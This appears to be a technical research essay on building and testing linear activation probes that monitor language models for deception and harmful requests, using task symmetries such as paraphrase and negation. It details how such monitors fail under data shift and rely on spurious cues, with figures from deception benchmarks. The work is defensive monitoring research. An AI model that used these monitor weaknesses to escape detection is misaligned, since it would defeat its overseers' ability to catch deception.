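# Using known task symmetries to build and test activation monitors

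## Activation monitors and task symmetries

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal computations and flags something its operators worry about, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. Google runs such monitors on its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Training a monitor requires labelled examples, but examples of what it should flag tend to be scarce.

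People often know more about a task than its labels show. For example, they know that rewording a harmful request leaves it harmful, and that adding "not" to a true statement makes it false. A task symmetry is a change to the input, like these, whose effect on the correct label is known in advance. In principle, developers could use task symmetries to create extra training examples, narrow the choice of classifiers, or check a classifier after training.

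### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector through a linear projection, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention layers also carry information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for the last word of a question can hold information about the whole question.

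An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token. In large models it can contain tens of thousands of numbers. Which layer to read is a practical choice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B after comparing layers on held-out data.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, and the usual choice is a linear one. It gives an activation h the score

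s(h) = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The vector w is the probe direction. Because a message has many tokens, the developer also needs a rule for combining them, such as averaging the activations or using only the last one.

Logistic regression finds w by trial and correction. It converts each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the sum of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Difference in means needs no such fitting. It subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one:

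w = μ₊ − μ₋

When examples come in matched pairs, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's cancels whatever the two members of each pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that difference in means identified truth directions better than the other linear techniques they tried. They also introduced a variant that multiplies the difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot anyway.

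### Scores, false alarms and cost

The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

AUROC = P(s(h₊) > s(h₋))

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse, which will matter for negation.

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks examples, but a deployed monitor has to raise an alarm above some threshold, and one with a high AUROC can still miss many cases there. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive episodes, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues tested monitors on conversations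 in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Their best probe caught 43% of these at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a monitor.

Probes remain attractive because they add almost no compute. The monitored model already computes the activations as it answers, so the only addition is the probe's own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models that monitor about equally well. They suggest running a probe on everything and sending only the uncertain cases to a model that uses more compute.

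### When the data shift

A probe learns whatever features separate the classes in its training data, and the property of concern is seldom the only one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the training datasets, but no probe in their main comparison reached 44% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. The accuracy of one probe, trained on activations from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, fell from 99.4% to zero.

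A test of what the probes had learned used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One probe correctly let through only 24.4% of these harmless requests, but 82.7% after GPT-4o reworded them. The set-up was harsh because each class came from a single dataset, so any difference in style between the two datasets would predict the label. But a developer who collects harmful examples from one place and ordinary traffic from another has much the same problem.

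A two-number example reproduces the mistake. Suppose an activation consists of one number for harm (0 or 1) and one for how-to phrasing (0 or 3, because the model represents phrasing more strongly). In the training data, every harmful request is phrased as a how-to and no harmless one is. The class averages are then (1, 3) and (0, 0), so difference in means gives w = (1, 3). The averages score 10 and 0, so the halfway threshold is 5. The monitor flags the bread request, (0, 3), which scores 9, but misses a harmful request that isn't phrased as a how-to, (1, 0), which scores 1.

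The vector (1, 3) is a spurious direction because it mostly tracks something correlated with the label in training, not the property itself. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it, and reports that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on such features. Measuring accuracy on more data of the same kind cannot expose them, because they are still correlated with the label there. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency seem to have relied on the learners' language and topic. Their average agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on new collections of texts.

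Some failures under data shift have other causes. Kramár and colleagues trace some of the trouble with very long prompts to how a probe combines its scores across tokens, and knowing that a paraphrase preserves the label doesn't obviously help with that problem.

### Task symmetries

Write x for an input, y(x) for its correct label, +1 or −1, and gx for the input after a change g. Write φ(x) for the activation that the model computes from x. The terms are then:

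- Task symmetry: y(gx) = π(y(x)), where π is a rule, known in advance, that turns the old label into the new one.
- Orbit: {gx : g in G}, all the versions of one input that a set of symmetries G produces, with the original among them.
- Invariance: y(gx) = y(x). The change leaves the label alone, and a probe that respects it gives both versions the same score.
- Sign-flip symmetry: y(gx) = −y(x). The change reverses the label, and the probe's score, measured from its threshold, should change sign.
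- Equivariance: φ(gx) = Mφ(x), where M is a fixed transformation that depends on g but not on x. Changing the input changes the activation in a known, matching way.

The formula for equivariance follows *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which studied image recognition and required only approximate equality. For one older image descriptor, mirroring the picture only reorders the numbers in the vector, so M is a permutation. If M is the identity matrix, the activation is invariant. Lenc and Vedaldi note that some M always exists when the activation retains all the information in the input, so the definition is informative only if M is simple, for instance linear. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learns M from data, with one matrix for each basic transformation, starting from the identity matrix.

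A symmetry of the label is a property of the task, and the activations may not share it. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that paraphrases of a sentence cluster together in activation space. But David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a single typo, which rarely changes what a request means, rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, though most of the effect fades within about ten tokens.

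Negation can also make probes fail in a more systematic way. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and generalised well only in the middle layers. The likeliest explanation is that the "not" had yet to affect what the probe measured in the early layers, so the score stayed the same when the label flipped.

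The following six changes recur in work on language models. None is exact for every text.

| Change | Effect on the label | Example | How it can fail to be exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Unchanged | "How do I open a locked car?" becomes "What is the way into a car that is locked?" | The new wording can be stronger, vaguer or more suspicious than the old |
| Translation | Unchanged | An English request becomes the same request in Spanish | Meaning can shift: "bank" must become either a financial institution or a riverside |
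| Negation | Truth reverses | "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is not in France" | "All the guests did not leave" can mean that none left or that some stayed |
| Role swap | The two parties' labels change places | "The clerk deceived the manager" becomes "The manager deceived the clerk" | Responsibility can change: a manager who orders a clerk to hide a loss has authority that a clerk lacks |
| Turn parity | Moving one turn exchanges "mine" and "yours"; moving two restores them | A piece that belongs to the player about to move belongs to the opponent one turn later | A skipped turn, a captured piece or a third speaker breaks the alternation |
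| Answer-order swap | The letter of the correct option changes; its content does not | Options A and B trade places | An option such as "none of the above" refers to its position |

The entries in the effect column depend on what the probe is meant to detect. Swapping "clerk" and "manager" reverses the answer to "who deceived whom?" but doesn't change the answer to "did anyone deceive anyone?" Negating a statement reverses its truth value, but negating a harmful request does not reliably make it harmless.

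Even very light edits do not always preserve a message's intent. David and colleagues used another language model to check whether messages kept their intent after typing errors were added, and it classified 94.6% of pairs as preserved. If it was right about the other 5.4%, about one edited copy in twenty has an uncertain label, which is tolerable in a large training set but awkward in a test that requires perfect agreement.

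### What a symmetry can be used for

The most direct way to use a known symmetry is to add transformed copies to the training data, each with the label that the symmetry assigns. In the two-number example, suppose the developer rewords requests of both classes so that each class appears equally often with and without how-to phrasing. The averages become (1, 1.5) for harmful requests and (0, 1.5) for harmless ones, so difference in means gives w = (1, 0), and the monitor does not flag the bread request. If the developer reworded only the harmful class, so that half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones were phrased as how-tos, w would be (1, 1.5) and the monitor would still flag the bread request.

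Generated text also has its own regularities. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, had a language model write new spam messages from one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using generated messages to increase the positive examples tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of those messages.

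The number of transformed copies needed also depends on the symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small networks to classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. A few transformed copies of each shape were enough for shifts and changes of scale, while distortions that alter angles took many more and still gave lower accuracy. That ordering may not carry over to text, where no formula generates an exact paraphrase. Another difference is that their augmentation trained the whole network, whereas training a probe leaves the network unchanged, so extra copies can only help choose among directions already present in the activations.

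A developer can instead build the symmetry into the probe, either by restricting w so that the scores must obey it or by adding a penalty to the training objective when they do not. For a linear probe, the restriction is a set of linear equations on w. Santos-Escriche and colleagues caution that exact constraints can be too restrictive when the symmetry holds only approximately. They also note that AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, replaced the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2 with transformed training data.

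The remaining use of task symmetries is to test the finished probe without changing how it is trained. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this kind of testing from software engineering to language processing with a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that preserve the label and check that the prediction stays the same. Its directional tests check that the prediction moves in a known way when the input changes. Practitioners who had the tool wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

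CheckList tests a model's predictions, but a consistency check works the same way on a probe's scores. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, such a check compares two outputs with each other, not with a correct answer, so it can run on unlabelled text. For the same reason, passing is weak evidence by itself. A probe that gives every input the same score, for example, passes every invariance test.

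### Symmetries of a network's coordinates

A different kind of symmetry changes the network's weights and keeps the input text fixed. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, although its activations would have different values. Lenc and Vedaldi distinguish equivariance, φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x), which compares one network's activations on two inputs, from equivalence, φ′(x) ≈ Eφ(x), which compares two networks' activations on one input.

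*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) works out how much freedom such coordinate symmetries leave. Suppose two models give identical output scores for every input, and each computes its scores from its final activations by a linear map. If the activations span the whole space and the maps discard nothing, an invertible linear transformation connects the two sets of activations. If the output maps include constants, the transformation may also include a shift, h′ = Ah + t. A linear probe on one model then has a counterpart on the other with different weights and identical scores. The result covers the final layer, but many monitors read from the middle of the network.

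Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw out a consequence for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Under h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but probe weights w have to become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, if the scores are to stay the same. Suppose A doubles the first of two coordinates. The activation (1, 1) turns into (2, 1) and the steering vector (1, 0) into (2, 0), while the probe (1, 0) has to turn into (½, 0) to go on giving a score of 1. A plain difference in means transforms like a steering vector. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹, as in the variant above, makes it transform like a probe. (Yao and colleagues also use the word "orbit", but for the set of rewritten representations. The orbit of a task symmetry consists of inputs.)

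Coordinate symmetries matter most for transferring a monitor from one model to another. Lee and Kondor use them to transfer safety probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labels from the second. These symmetries carry no information about the task. If someone rotates the residual stream and the probe together, the score for "How to make a bread" does not change. A method designed for changes of coordinates can still happen to help with new data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the dataset. Probes that described each activation relative to a set of anchor examples reached an AUROC of 0.753 on a new set of mathematics problems, against 0.630 for ordinary probes. When transferred between two datasets of unsafe messages, they did no better than ordinary probes (0.779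 against 0.783).

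## How a known symmetry constrains a linear probe

Unlike a change of coordinates, a task symmetry rules out probe directions, and for a linear probe a short calculation shows how many. The calculation assumes equivariance, with R(g) as the matrix that belongs to the change g:

φ(gx) ≈ R(g)φ(x)

Treat the relation as exact for the moment. If g preserves the label, the probe has to give h and R(g)h the same score. Since w·R(g)h = (R(g)ᵀw)·h, where ᵀ stands for the transpose, the scores agree for every h only if R(g)ᵀw = w. If g reverses the label, the probe needs w·R(g)h + b = −(w·h + b). Setting h = 0 shows that b must be 0, which leaves R(g)ᵀw = −w. With χ(g) = 1 for changes that keep the label and χ(g) = −1 for changes that reverse it, one equation covers both cases:

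R(g)ᵀw = χ(g)w

The weights have to lie in the subspace of vectors that satisfy this equation for every g.

### Averaging over an orbit

Averaging turns any probe into one that satisfies the equation. Suppose the changes form a finite group G. This means that the set includes doing nothing, that two of its changes in a row amount to another change in the set, and that each change has an inverse there. Write |G| for the number of changes. For label-preserving changes, the average score over an orbit is

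(1/|G|) ∑ w·R(g)h = w·Ph, with P = (1/|G|) ∑ R(g)

where ∑ adds up over all g in G. Multiplying P by the matrix of any change k gives R(k)P = (1/|G|) ∑ R(kg). As kg runs through the same changes in a different order, the result is P again, and averaging over k gives PP = P. A matrix with this property is a projection. P keeps the part of an activation that every change leaves alone and deletes the rest.

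Because w·Ph = (Pᵀw)·h, averaging the scores is the same as running a single probe with weights Pᵀw. A developer who knows P can therefore average the weights once, so the monitor never has to process transformed copies of a message.

If every R(g) is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths as rotations and reflections do, then Pᵀ = P, and Pw is the closest vector to w that respects the symmetry. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove a version of this for predictors of any kind, provided that the changes leave the distribution of inputs as it was. They also define an average for changes that affect the output, which undoes the effect on the output before averaging. For labels that flip, it becomes a signed projection:

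P₋ = (1/|G|) ∑ χ(g)R(g)

This is a projection only if the signs multiply when changes are combined, so two label-reversing changes in a row must restore the label, as a double negation does.

### How many free weights remain

The smallest useful group contains one change g and doing nothing. Carrying out g twice restores the input, so RR = I, where R is short for R(g) and I is the identity matrix. The two projections are then P = (I + R)/2 and P₋ = (I − R)/2. In suitable coordinates, R multiplies p of the d directions by 1 and the other m by −1. So p + m = d, while p − m equals the trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries. Solving for p and m gives

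p = (d + trace R)/2 and m = (d − trace R)/2

An invariant probe has p free weights and a sign-flip probe has m. Suppose an activation holds 1,000 numbers and g reverses 10 directions, so that the trace is 980. The probe then has 990 free weights if g preserves the label, but only 10 if g reverses it. A negation and a paraphrase each supply one extra copy of every example, but when both change few directions, the negation narrows the choice of probe far more.

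For a larger group, the number of free weights is the trace of P (or of P₋). This is the average of the traces of the individual transformations, with a minus sign for those that flip the label. The size of the group does not determine this number. Elesedy and Zaidi give two extreme cases: invariance to mirroring one of d coordinates removes one weight, and invariance to all reorderings of the coordinates removes d − 1, because every coordinate must then have the same weight.

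In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) classified handwritten digits in images of 14 by 14 pixels and required the answer to stay the same under quarter turns. The trace for each rotation is the number of pixels it leaves in place, which is 196 for no rotation and 0 for each of the other three. The average of the four traces is 49, which is the number of inputs that remained in the constrained network.

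### A surface cue under negation

Whether a symmetry removes a spurious direction depends on how its transformation acts on that direction. For example, activations might have two coordinates, one for truth and one for a surface cue that correlates with truth in the training data. If true statements average (1, 3) and false ones average (−1, −3), the difference in means gives the probe w = (2, 6), which relies mostly on the cue.

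The developer now adds a negated copy of every statement, with the opposite label. Suppose negation reverses truth but leaves the cue unchanged, as it would if the cue were the topic. The copies of true statements average (−1, 3) and join the false class, while the copies of false statements average (1, −3) and join the true class. The class means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so w = (2, 0), which puts no weight on the cue.

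Negation flips other cues along with truth. If the training statements are all common knowledge, for example, the true ones are also the ones most people believe, and negation reverses both properties. The negated copies of true and false statements then average (−1, −3) and (1, 3), which were already the means of the false and true classes. The difference in means stays at (2, 6), however many negated copies the developer adds.

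The signed projection (I − R)/2 produces both results, multiplying the cue by 0 in the first case and by 1 in the second. If the cue flips in a share q of statements, regardless of their class, the result lies in between, with w = (2, 6q). For example, q = 0.1 gives w = (2, 0.6).

The method can also destroy the signal in early layers, where the "not" may not have affected the truth coordinate yet. If negation changes neither coordinate, the negated copies of true statements still average (1, 3) but are labeled "false". Both class means become (0, 0), so difference in means finds no direction.

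### Augmentation, penalty and tying

For a linear probe, augmentation, a penalty for inconsistent scores and an outright restriction on the weights (hard tying) are closely related.

Start with the penalty. Let h_g be the activation of the copy that g produces, and h̄ the mean activation of the orbit. A natural measure of inconsistency is the variance of the scores within the orbit:

(1/|G|) ∑ (w·h_g − w·h̄)² = wᵀSw, with S = (1/|G|) ∑ (h_g − h̄)(h_g − h̄)ᵀ

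The constant b cancels out. Averaged over the training examples, S is the within-orbit covariance, which captures the directions in which copies of the same input differ. The same formula applies to a sign-flip symmetry after multiplying each copy's activation by χ(g) and fixing b at 0. VINC-S, a method for training truth probes, uses this kind of penalty. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) prove in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that the total covariance splits into a between-orbit part and a within-orbit part, and that averaging over orbits removes exactly the within-orbit part.

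To see what the penalty does to a probe, write Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ for the difference in means. Δ is the vector that minimises ½w·w − w·Δ. Adding (λ/2)wᵀSw, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, changes the minimiser to

w = (I + λS)⁻¹Δ

The penalty divides the weight along a direction by 1 + λv, where v is the variance of the copies in that direction. Directions in which the copies are identical keep their full weight, and the weight on every other direction shrinks towards zero as λ grows. In the example where the cue ignores negation, the signed copies of a true statement are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which differ only in the cue, with variance 9. The penalty changes the weights from Δ = (2, 6) to (2, 0.6) at λ = 1 and about (2, 0.07) at λ = 10. In the example where the cue flips with truth, the signed copies are identical, so S = 0 and no value of λ changes the probe.

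Augmentation turns out to contain the same penalty. If the probe minimises squared error, the average error over the copies of an example with label y is

(1/|G|) ∑ (y − w·h_g − b)² = (y − w·h̄ − b)² + wᵀSw

because the mean of a set of squares is the square of the mean plus the variance. Training on all the copies is therefore the same as training on orbit means with a penalty of fixed strength 1. In logistic regression the extra term is roughly ½p(1 − p)wᵀSw, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the positive class. The factor ½p(1 − p) is 0.125 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.005 when p is 0.99, so augmentation puts little pressure on examples that the probe already classifies confidently.

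A penalty of strength 1 is enough to enforce the symmetry when the symmetry is exact and label-preserving and the augmentation uses the whole group. The orbit mean is then Ph, so the first term depends only on the part of w that respects the symmetry. The rest of w affects only the penalty, so its best value is zero. Similarly, Duan and Montúfar prove that, with squared error and orthogonal matrices, full augmentation and hard tying have the same optimum for rank-limited linear maps with several outputs. They also show that as the penalty grows, the solution moves continuously towards the tied one.

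Their theorem does not cover logistic regression, but a direct argument works for a single linear probe. Logistic loss is convex, so the loss at the average score is never higher than the average loss. Replacing w by Pᵀw therefore never increases the loss on the augmented data. If the matrices are orthogonal, the replacement doesn't increase the usual penalty on large weights either, so the best probe is the tied one.

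In Duan and Montúfar's digit experiment, which started from 1,000 images, augmentation and tying reached similar accuracy late in training, and the penalty came close at a suitable λ. The part of the weights that broke the symmetry tended towards zero under augmentation but not under a penalty of finite strength, because the penalized network was training on unrotated images.

The practical differences concern what the developer has to know:

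- Tying requires R(g), or at least the subspace of allowed weights. It adds no examples and reduces the number of weights to fit.
- Augmentation requires only transformed text and its labels, but the language model has to process every copy. The digit experiment needed four times as many images.
- A penalty computed from copies doesn't require R(g) either. It compares copies with each other, so it can also use text without labels.

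Both methods that use copies can remove only the directions along which those copies differ. With n original examples and |G| versions of each, S covers at most n(|G| − 1) directions. Three hundred paraphrase pairs therefore constrain at most 300 of 1,000 directions, and the penalty does not affect the rest, even if later paraphrases would vary along them. Chen and colleagues find that when a developer samples only some of the possible copies, the reduction in variance depends on how much the sampled copies differ from one another, so near-identical rewordings add little.

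Duan and Montúfar also cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues in which networks that had learned an invariance from augmentation quickly lost it as the data shifted, while networks trained with a penalty kept it. Monitors trained with augmentation may have the same problem, since they are often used on text unlike their training data.

### How many examples the symmetry saves

Fewer free weights should mean that the probe needs fewer labelled examples. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the gain exactly for linear regression. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, that the changes act as orthogonal matrices, and that the true function is linear and exactly symmetric, with independent noise of variance σ² in the labels. With n examples and n > d + 1, averaging the fitted weights over the group lowers the expected squared error by

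σ²a/(n − d − 1)

where a is the number of directions that averaging removes. Their general theorem covers outputs that change with the input, so it also applies to sign-flip symmetries.

Under the same assumptions, an ordinary fit has an expected excess error of σ²d/(n − d − 1) above the unavoidable noise, so averaging removes a fraction a/d of that excess. Restricting the weights before fitting reduces it further. A probe with k free weights has an expected excess error of σ²k/(n − k − 1), so it needs 11k + 1 examples to bring this down to a tenth of the noise variance. In the 1,000-number case above, an unrestricted probe needs 11,001 examples. The invariant probe, with 990 free weights, needs 10,891 (about 1% fewer), and the sign-flip probe, with 10, needs 111 (about 99% fewer). Both symmetries come from groups of two elements, so the size of the group alone does not determine the saving.

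Chen and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic in a simulation. They estimated the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian whose true mean stays the same when you reverse the order of its coordinates. Reversal has trace 0, so the mean has only 50 free values, and using the symmetry halved the average squared error.

Other theorems concern kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training inputs and so can fit curved functions. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) prove that invariance to a finite group G multiplies the effective number of examples by |G|, the size of the group. They assume a smooth target function that is exactly invariant, and inputs on a smooth closed surface of fixed dimension. Up to constant factors, no method can do better in the worst case. When the group is continuous,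 such as all rotations, invariance can also lower the effective dimension, which makes the error fall faster as examples accumulate.

The full saving, a factor of |G|, may take a great deal of data to appear. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) studies inputs spread evenly over a sphere and groups that reorder the inputs' coordinates. In this setting, the saving depends on the share of functions at each level of complexity that are invariant, and this share approaches 1/|G| only for complicated functions. As the number of examples grows, more complicated functions determine the error and the saving approaches |G|, but in high dimensions this can happen very slowly.

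The same formula also explains why a linear probe behaves differently. For functions of degree one, the invariant share is the average trace, which equals the count of free weights from above, divided by d. For the label-preserving change that reverses 10 of 1,000 directions, this share is 0.99, far from ½. A developer who doubles a training set with paraphrases should therefore not expect the same effect as doubling the number of labelled examples.

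Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, reach a similar conclusion for the case where the dimension d grows with the number of examples. Invariance reduces the required number of examples by a factor of order d^α, where α measures how rare invariant polynomials are. For cyclic shifts of a signal with d entries, α = 1, so the factor is of order d, which is the size of the group. For signals built from d frequencies, the group of shifts is infinite, but the factor is still only of order d.

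They also find that averaging a kernel predictor's outputs after training brings no significant gain, whereas augmentation is equivalent to building in the invariance and brings the full gain. This is compatible with the strict improvement that Elesedy and Zaidi prove for averaging, because a strict improvement can be small. For the sign-flip probe with 10 free weights, 50 training examples and no noise, ordinary least squares has 1,000 weights to determine, and the smallest weights that fit the data recover on average only 5% of the true weight vector. Averaging afterwards removes the parts that break the symmetry but cannot recover the missing 95%. A probe whose weights are tied before training has only 10 unknowns and recovers them exactly. Since probes often have fewer labelled examples than weights, imposing the symmetry during training matters much more than averaging scores at the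 end.

These theorems all apply to predicting numbers under squared error, while a monitor usually has to separate two classes. Chen and colleagues extend part of the theory to other losses, including those for classification. The theorems also assume that transformed inputs are as common as the originals, which is a more serious limitation. Negated statements are rarer than plain ones in most text, and a monitor on an English-language service may see few requests in Spanish. In such cases, using the symmetry can improve the probe on rare inputs but do little for its average error. Measured learning curves are a better guide to how much training data a symmetry saves on real activations.

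### When no single matrix describes the change

A network's output can respect a symmetry even if no R(g) exists at the layer the probe reads. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, by Bökman and Kahl, gives a small example. The network takes two numbers, its hidden unit reads only the first, and its output is always 0, so swapping the inputs never changes the output. The inputs (1, 2) and (1, 3) both produce a hidden value of 1, but their swapped versions produce 2 and 3. No function, linear or not, can map 1 to both values, because the hidden unit has discarded the second number, which determines the result of the swap. Bökman and Kahl note that the example is somewhat unnatural, and the image classifiers they trained to ignore mirroring came close to having a suitable matrix at every layer. However, they tested only one symmetry of images, which provides little evidence about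 negation in a language model.

Even where a good matrix exists, finding it takes data. *Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) estimates R(g) by least squares from pairs of original and transformed inputs, which requires more pairs than the activation has dimensions.

A more common difficulty with text is that the effect of a change differs between inputs. "Paraphrase" names a huge family of edits, and the edit that rewords one sentence may make no sense in another. The activations then follow

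φ(gx) = R(g)φ(x) + e(g, x)

where e is a remainder that depends on the input. The remainder adds w·e to the score of the copy, and its variance enters the penalty. If the remainders point in every direction, S has no direction with zero variance left, and exact invariance would require w = 0.

A moderate penalty handles this better than hard tying does. Suppose copies vary independently along truth and the cue, with variances of 0.01 and 9. With Δ = (2, 6) and λ = 10, the weights are about (1.8, 0.07), so the probe keeps most of its truth weight and almost none of its cue weight. At λ = 10,000 both weights are close to zero, but the truth weight is about 300 times the cue weight. The scores are tiny, but the direction is excellent, and AUROC depends only on the direction. In general, a very large penalty turns the probe towards S⁻¹Δ, which resembles the covariance-corrected difference in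 means but uses the covariance within orbits instead of the overall covariance. This direction is good only if truth varies less between copies, relative to the gap between the classes, than the cue does.

Negation raises a similar problem because models may represent a negated statement more weakly than a plain one. Suppose negation turns a truth value of 1 into −0.8 and leaves the cue unchanged. The only solution to R(g)ᵀw = −w is then w = 0, so tying based on the exact equation would discard the truth direction because of a small discrepancy. Augmentation multiplies the truth coordinate by (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and the cue by 0, which gives w = (1.8, 0).

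Averaging also loses some of its properties when the changes do not form a group. Suppose a rewording halves the cue and leaves truth unchanged. Averaging the original and the reworded copy multiplies the cue by ¾, which removes only part of it. Averaging again multiplies the cue by ¾ again, so the average is no longer a projection. Chen and colleagues show that averaging still reduces variance without a group structure, provided that each change preserves the distribution of the data. Bietti and colleagues obtain savings for sets of small distortions that do not form a group, and the savings depend on the size of the set.

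If the label itself is only roughly symmetric, the constraint introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and variance, in which averaging always removes the variation within orbits but also shifts the estimate by an amount that grows with the mismatch between original and transformed data. In the regression setting above, with inputs of variance 1, suppose that the correct weight on one of the forbidden directions is t instead of 0. Averaging removes the error of σ²/(n − d − 1) caused by noise in that direction but adds an error of t², so it helps only while n is below d + 1 + σ²/t². With d = 1,000, σ = 1 and t = 0.1, this threshold is 1,101 examples, and beyond it the unconstrained probe is more accurate. With a penalty, the developer can choose a smaller λ as labelled data accumulate, whereas hard tying keeps the weight at zero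 regardless of the data.

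## Experiments on models whose symmetries are known exactly

Changes to board games and images can be exact symmetries, unlike most changes to text. A program can compute the correct label for every position in a game, and a quarter turn moves the pixels of every picture in the same way. Researchers have used games and images to find out whether a network learns a symmetry that was not built into it, and what a probe gains if it does.

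### Othello-GPT and turn parity

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict which moves could come next, and they never gave it the rules or a picture of the board.

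*Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, used probes to check whether its activations contain the board anyway. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this well but linear ones did not, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, raised the accuracy of linear probes by labelling discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. Linear probes for black and white reached at most 75.0% accuracy at any layer, while always guessing the most likely colour for each square and turn gave 61.8%. Linear probes for mine and theirs reached 99.6%, slightly more than the 98.7% of the nonlinear probes for black and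 white.

The gap arises because a linear probe can't compute a product. Let u be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when u and p have the same sign, so its colour is the product pu. Suppose the activation stores u and p as two coordinates. Black discs then appear at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can classify more than three of these four cases correctly. If the cases are equally common, both colours average (0, 0), so difference in means finds no direction. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) is enough to distinguish mine from theirs.

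The equation for symmetric probes gives the same answer. Swapping the colour of every disc and also the player about to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. The swap preserves u and reverses p, so R(g) multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by −1. It also reverses the colour label, so a colour probe must satisfy R(g)ᵀw = −w. This allows only weights of the form (0, a), which make the probe depend on whose turn it is and not on the disc. The swap leaves the mine/theirs label unchanged, so a probe for that label must satisfy R(g)ᵀw = w. This allows only weights of the form (a, 0), which make the probe depend only on u, the correct coordinate.

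This symmetry belongs to the rules of the game, and a developer could not apply it by editing the input. Black always starts, so the swapped position could arise after the same number of moves only if a player had to pass. The argument also came after the fact, since Nanda and colleagues call the mine/theirs code sensible "in hindsight". Programmers of game-playing networks had already applied the same symmetry to the input. *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (2020) explains that a program can turn a chessboard around and recolour its pieces so that White is always about to move. Othello-GPT learned the relative view from lists of moves, without this preprocessing.

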